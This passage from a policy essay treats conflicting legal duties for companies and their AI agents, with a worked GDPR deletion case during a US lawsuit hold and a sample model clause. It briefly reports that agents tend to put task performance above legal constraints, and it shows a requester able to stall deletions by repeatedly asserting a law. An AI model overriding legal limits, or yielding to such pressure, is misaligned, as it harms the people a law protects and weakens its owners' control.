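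| Step | Reason | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy out the exact words of each duty | Summaries often demand more than the law does | Both texts, with dates |
| 2. Check whether each text is binding | A letter or draft statement may create no duty | Who issued it, under what power, and whether it is in force |
| 3. Name who owes each duty | Duties on two separate companies may not conflict | The legal entity, and who controls the data or product |
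| 4. Check where each law applies | Two laws can conflict only where both apply | The users, data or acts that both laws cover |
| 5. Look for exceptions in both laws | Legislators may have foreseen the problem | Each exception, and why it does or doesn't apply |
| 6. Try segmentation or redesign | The product may be at fault, not the laws | The options, their costs, and who assessed them |
| 7. Ask for authorisation | An authority may permit what its law forbids | The application and the answer |
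| 8. Consider exit | Withdrawing part of a service may satisfy both laws | What the company could stop doing, and whether it should have to |
| 9. Declare impossibility | The company has now checked the alternatives | The act, company, users and period affected, and a review date |

The first five steps mostly involve reading, so they come before anyone pays engineers or petitions a regulator. Authorisation comes after redesign because a regulator will probably ask why the company could not solve the problem itself. The company should also check that requesting authorisation is lawful. China's order about oil refineries leaves this unclear. Exit comes late because judges disagree about whether it counts as compliance. A company that thinks it should not have to leave a market should say so rather than omit the option.

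A company that finds an action satisfying both laws may still have a tension or an obstacle to record. If it is a tension, the company must still comply with both laws. If it is an obstacle, federal law may override a state law in the United States, but a court has to decide that.

### What companies already record

Kurtz and Krawiecka propose that companies keep a register of conflicting requirements. Each entry would list the requirements, the jurisdictions, the nature of the conflict, how the company manages it, and the remaining risk. The register is useful, but it has no field for the actions the company considered.

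One of their examples shows why that field matters. They call China's rules on filing details of algorithms "directly incompatible" with European and American protection of trade secrets. But trade secret law mainly stops other people from taking or revealing a secret, and does not generally forbid the owner to show it to a regulator. A developer that files its own algorithm may lose something valuable, which is a tension. It would be an impossibility only if some law forbade the filing, as an export control might, and the register would have to quote that law.

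Etemad recommends that a committee record its reasons when an organisation must trade one aim against another. Etemad also estimates that organisations assessing each Canadian jurisdiction separately missed 15% of requirements on average, which is a good reason to list every duty before comparing any.

Privacy law already makes companies keep some of these records. The California regulation *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 7101* requires businesses to log each privacy request, their response and the basis for any denial, and keep the log for at least 24 months. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) commends a "data deletion matrix" that lists the legal basis and retention period for each type of data. A company could add the nine records to documents like these.

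A lawyer should decide how to word them. *Commentary on Managing International Legal Holds* (2023), from the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, notes that US courts typically treat a company's internal notices about preserving evidence as confidential legal communications. Courts elsewhere often do so only if outside lawyers were involved.

### What to leave to the model

Only the companies involved can redesign a product, apply for a licence or leave a market. The developer and deployer should therefore work through the nine steps in advance for every conflict they can foresee, and write down the resolution. The model should recognise cases the resolution covers, collect the facts, carry out the resolution and escalate cases that do not fit.

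*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes advance resolution further by proposing that every AI agent have a "legal interlock", software that runs legal clauses its owner has already accepted. Agents bound by the same contract would run the same version of its clauses, so they would treat the same request the same way. The interlock would also record what an agent did and under whose authority, even if the agent existed for only thirty seconds.

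Another reason for caution is that agents tend to prioritise task performance over legal constraints, according to *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which introduces a benchmark based on US copyright law. An agent that does this might too readily conclude that an inconvenient law does not apply.

On the other hand, nobody can foresee every case, and a written resolution may be wrong within months. Lawfare's workshop proceedings point out that asking a lawyer about every legal question would make agents much less efficient. They also note that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger.

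When no resolution fits, a model should be free to look for an action that complies with both laws, but only people should declare that none exists, however skilled the model is at law. A model can show that two laws are compatible by finding one action that satisfies both, which a person can then check. To show that they are incompatible, it has to rule out every action open to the company, including redesigns and licences it knows nothing about. Leaving that decision to people also keeps responsibility with the developer and deployer. Some workshop participants worried that giving agents legal duties would draw attention away from developers.

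### When refusing breaks the law

Refusing satisfies two prohibitions, but it breaches a law that requires an answer, such as a duty to tell buyers about a product recall.

The GDPR's deadline for replying to a deletion request still applies if the agent refuses. Even when the company may lawfully keep the data, it must tell the person why and that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. A reply that says only "I can't help with that" doesn't meet these requirements.

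California has a similar rule. According to Prighter's *Requests to Delete*, a business that refuses a deletion request must explain why in detail, including any conflict with another law, unless the law forbids it to explain. It must also delete whatever the exception does not cover, and may use what it keeps only for the purpose that justified keeping it.

### A deletion request during a lawsuit

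An invented American company sells stepladders online in the United States and Ireland. American customers are suing it over hinges that snapped. American law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, so the company's lawyers have issued a legal hold, an instruction not to delete records about the ladder. Nora, a customer in Dublin, proves her identity and asks the company's AI agent to erase everything it holds about her. Her request is valid under the GDPR. The agent finds 60 records:

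| Records | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about her own broken hinge | 6 | Keep for the lawsuit |
| Invoices that tax law requires the company to keep | 4 | Keep for the tax authority |
| A log showing that she read the ladder's safety page | 1 | Ask a lawyer |
| Marketing profile, other browsing and chats about paint | 49 | Delete |

The agent would be wrong to tell Nora that European law requires deletion, American law forbids it, and the company therefore cannot comply. If it did, it would keep all 60 records, although no law requires the company to keep the last 49. For the six messages, it would also overlook the GDPR's exception for data needed for legal claims.

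Human staff make similar mistakes. Thirty-two European data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests in 2025, and 764 organisations responded. The European Data Protection Board reports that some applied the exceptions automatically instead of assessing each case. One applied its longest retention period to all its data.

The opposite mistake is to erase all 60 records and tell Nora the job is done. She would be satisfied, but the American customers would lose evidence that another hinge had failed. A US court could tell the jury to presume that the missing messages were unfavourable to the company, or even enter judgment against it.

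In a sound answer, the agent first restricts all 60 records so that nobody can use or delete them while it checks. It then follows the resolution the lawyers wrote when they issued the hold. It deletes the 49 records, tells the company's suppliers to do the same, and moves the six messages to a store that only the legal team can open. The accounts department keeps the invoices. Nobody may use any of these records for marketing or training a model. The agent sends the safety-page log to a lawyer, because the company can make up for a short delay but cannot recover a deleted record.

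The agent also has to delete Nora's details from its own memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that people widely assume such deletion is a solved problem when it is not. It found no benchmark that tests one privacy policy across all the places where an agent handles data. The agent should therefore search again after deleting, and tell Nora only what it has confirmed:

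> We have deleted your marketing profile, your chats about paint and all but one of your browsing records from our active systems. Backup copies will expire within 30 days. We have kept four invoices because tax law requires it, and six messages about your ladder because we need them for legal claims. We will delete them when those reasons no longer apply. A colleague in our legal team is checking the remaining browsing record and will write to you by 14 May. You can complain to the Data Protection Commission or go to court.

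The lawyers should approve in advance what the agent may say about the lawsuit. Occasionally a company may want to keep a hold secret, for example because the person is under investigation and might destroy evidence. The Sedona Conference calls this a "silent hold" and says the GDPR allows it in exceptional circumstances. In such a case, a lawyer should write the reply, and nobody should tell the person that the company has deleted everything.

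A lawyer also has to confirm that the company may keep the six messages, by weighing its need for them in the lawsuit against Nora's rights. The lawyer should set a date for reviewing the hold, or the company might still have the messages after the lawsuit ends.

Holds can still create real conflicts. In 2011, before the GDPR, Rashbaum, Knouff and Albert warned in *U.S. Legal Holds Across Borders* that an American hold might violate European law. Suppose the American court ordered the company to keep every customer's chats, including Nora's about paint. The company could hardly argue that it needed unrelated chats like hers for a claim about hinges. It should ask the court to narrow the order. If the court refused, the company could declare an impossibility for the unrelated chats only, provided it had also dealt with exit.

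### A sample clause

OpenAI and Anthropic do not tell their models how to choose between two countries' laws. A short clause could at least tell a model what to do until a person has chosen:

> If two legal duties seem to conflict, follow the company's written resolution for that case. If there is none, look for an action you have permission to take that satisfies both duties. Do not take an irreversible step that either duty may forbid. Do not declare that compliance is impossible. As far as the law allows, tell the user what you have done and what is undecided. Send the case to the legal team with the text of both duties and the nearest deadline.

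For the first test, suppose Nora criticised a builder in her chats, and he wants them kept. He emails the agent, says he is about to sue, and cites a real law on preserving evidence. Under the clause, the agent pauses the deletion because a duty may forbid it. That is reasonable once, but he could block the deletion indefinitely by sending more emails. The clause needs another sentence: "If someone claims that a law applies, pause once while the legal team checks, and continue if it rejects the claim." The company must also have someone available to check, because if nobody reviews the pause, the agent has in effect refused to delete the chats.

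The second test uses the pharmacy chatbot that a court forbids to mention liver damage and a foreign regulator requires to warn about it. A customer in the regulator's country tries to buy the medicine at two in the morning, when no lawyer is available. The clause directs the chatbot to look for an action that satisfies both requirements, such as holding the sale until a pharmacist can speak to the customer. This works only if the deployer has permitted the chatbot to hold sales.

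But the customer may already have taken the medicine and have yellowing skin, a sign of liver trouble. The clause doesn't cover emergencies, so it needs one more sentence: "If waiting could endanger someone, direct them to urgent help first." The chatbot can tell the customer to see a doctor immediately without saying anything about the medicine.

### Which mistake costs more

When a company wrongly claims that it cannot obey both laws, most of the harm falls on the people whom the neglected law protects. Nora's 49 records would stay in the company's systems, where a hacker might find them, and she would probably never learn that the explanation was wrong. The company would save some work unless a regulator noticed.

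When a company fails to notice that it cannot obey both laws, it breaks one of them without realising it. It may have to pay a fine, and in some countries its local staff may be punished. Other people can be harmed too, as the American customers would be if the company deleted evidence. These mistakes are more likely to be discovered, because someone usually has a reason to complain.

Companies have good reasons to avoid mistakes that hurt them, so regulators and specification writers should watch especially for false impossibilities. These are also likely to outnumber missed impossibilities. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 deletion requests, of which 20 involve a real impossibility. It flags 18 of those, but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200. Only 18 of its 218 flags, about 8%, are correct.

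This is another reason for a person to review every flag. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 218 flags takes about 55 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 requests would take 2,500. A lawyer would not see the two impossibilities the agent missed, so the company should also check a sample of the requests the agent did not flag.

How to balance the two errors depends on what the company can undo. An agent should readily pause a deletion, because the company can still delete the record next week. It should be slower to hold back a safety warning, because the customer may be hurt in the meantime.

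### Overstated conflicts and companies left exposed

Critics of business may object that a formal procedure gives companies a respectable way to escape regulation, since a company could fill in all nine records and still reach the answer it wanted. The risk is serious because companies do overstate conflicts. The law firm Finnegan describes an American lawsuit in which the judge found that Continental had not shown that the GDPR required its redactions. Finnegan adds that the ruling does not settle every conflict between the GDPR and American rules on evidence.

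The records make such claims easier to challenge, so the company should send the records to both authorities with its declaration wherever that is lawful. The declaration should cover only the acts it names and lapse on its review date unless the company renews it.

A company should not benefit from its own poor preparation either. Under California's privacy rules, which Greenberg Traurig's *CCPA Regulations* reproduces, a business without adequate procedures for handling requests cannot claim that answering one takes disproportionate effort.

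Companies have the opposite complaint, that a strict test leaves them exposed while authorities decide. They are right that asking for a licence or a ruling does not normally suspend a duty. The ladder company might wait months for the American court to narrow its order, while the GDPR gives it at most three months to answer Nora. It can reduce the risk by restricting the data and telling both authorities promptly, but some duties allow no middle course, such as a bank's duty to make or block a payment.

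Rather than relax the test, authorities should suspend penalties for a limited time when a company has reported the conflict early, completed the first eight steps and chosen the course that is easiest to reverse. Relaxing the test would also excuse companies that could have obeyed both laws. Courts can already show leniency after the fact, as in *Rogers* and the Telekom Deutschland case, but a company cannot be sure of it when it has to choose which law to break.
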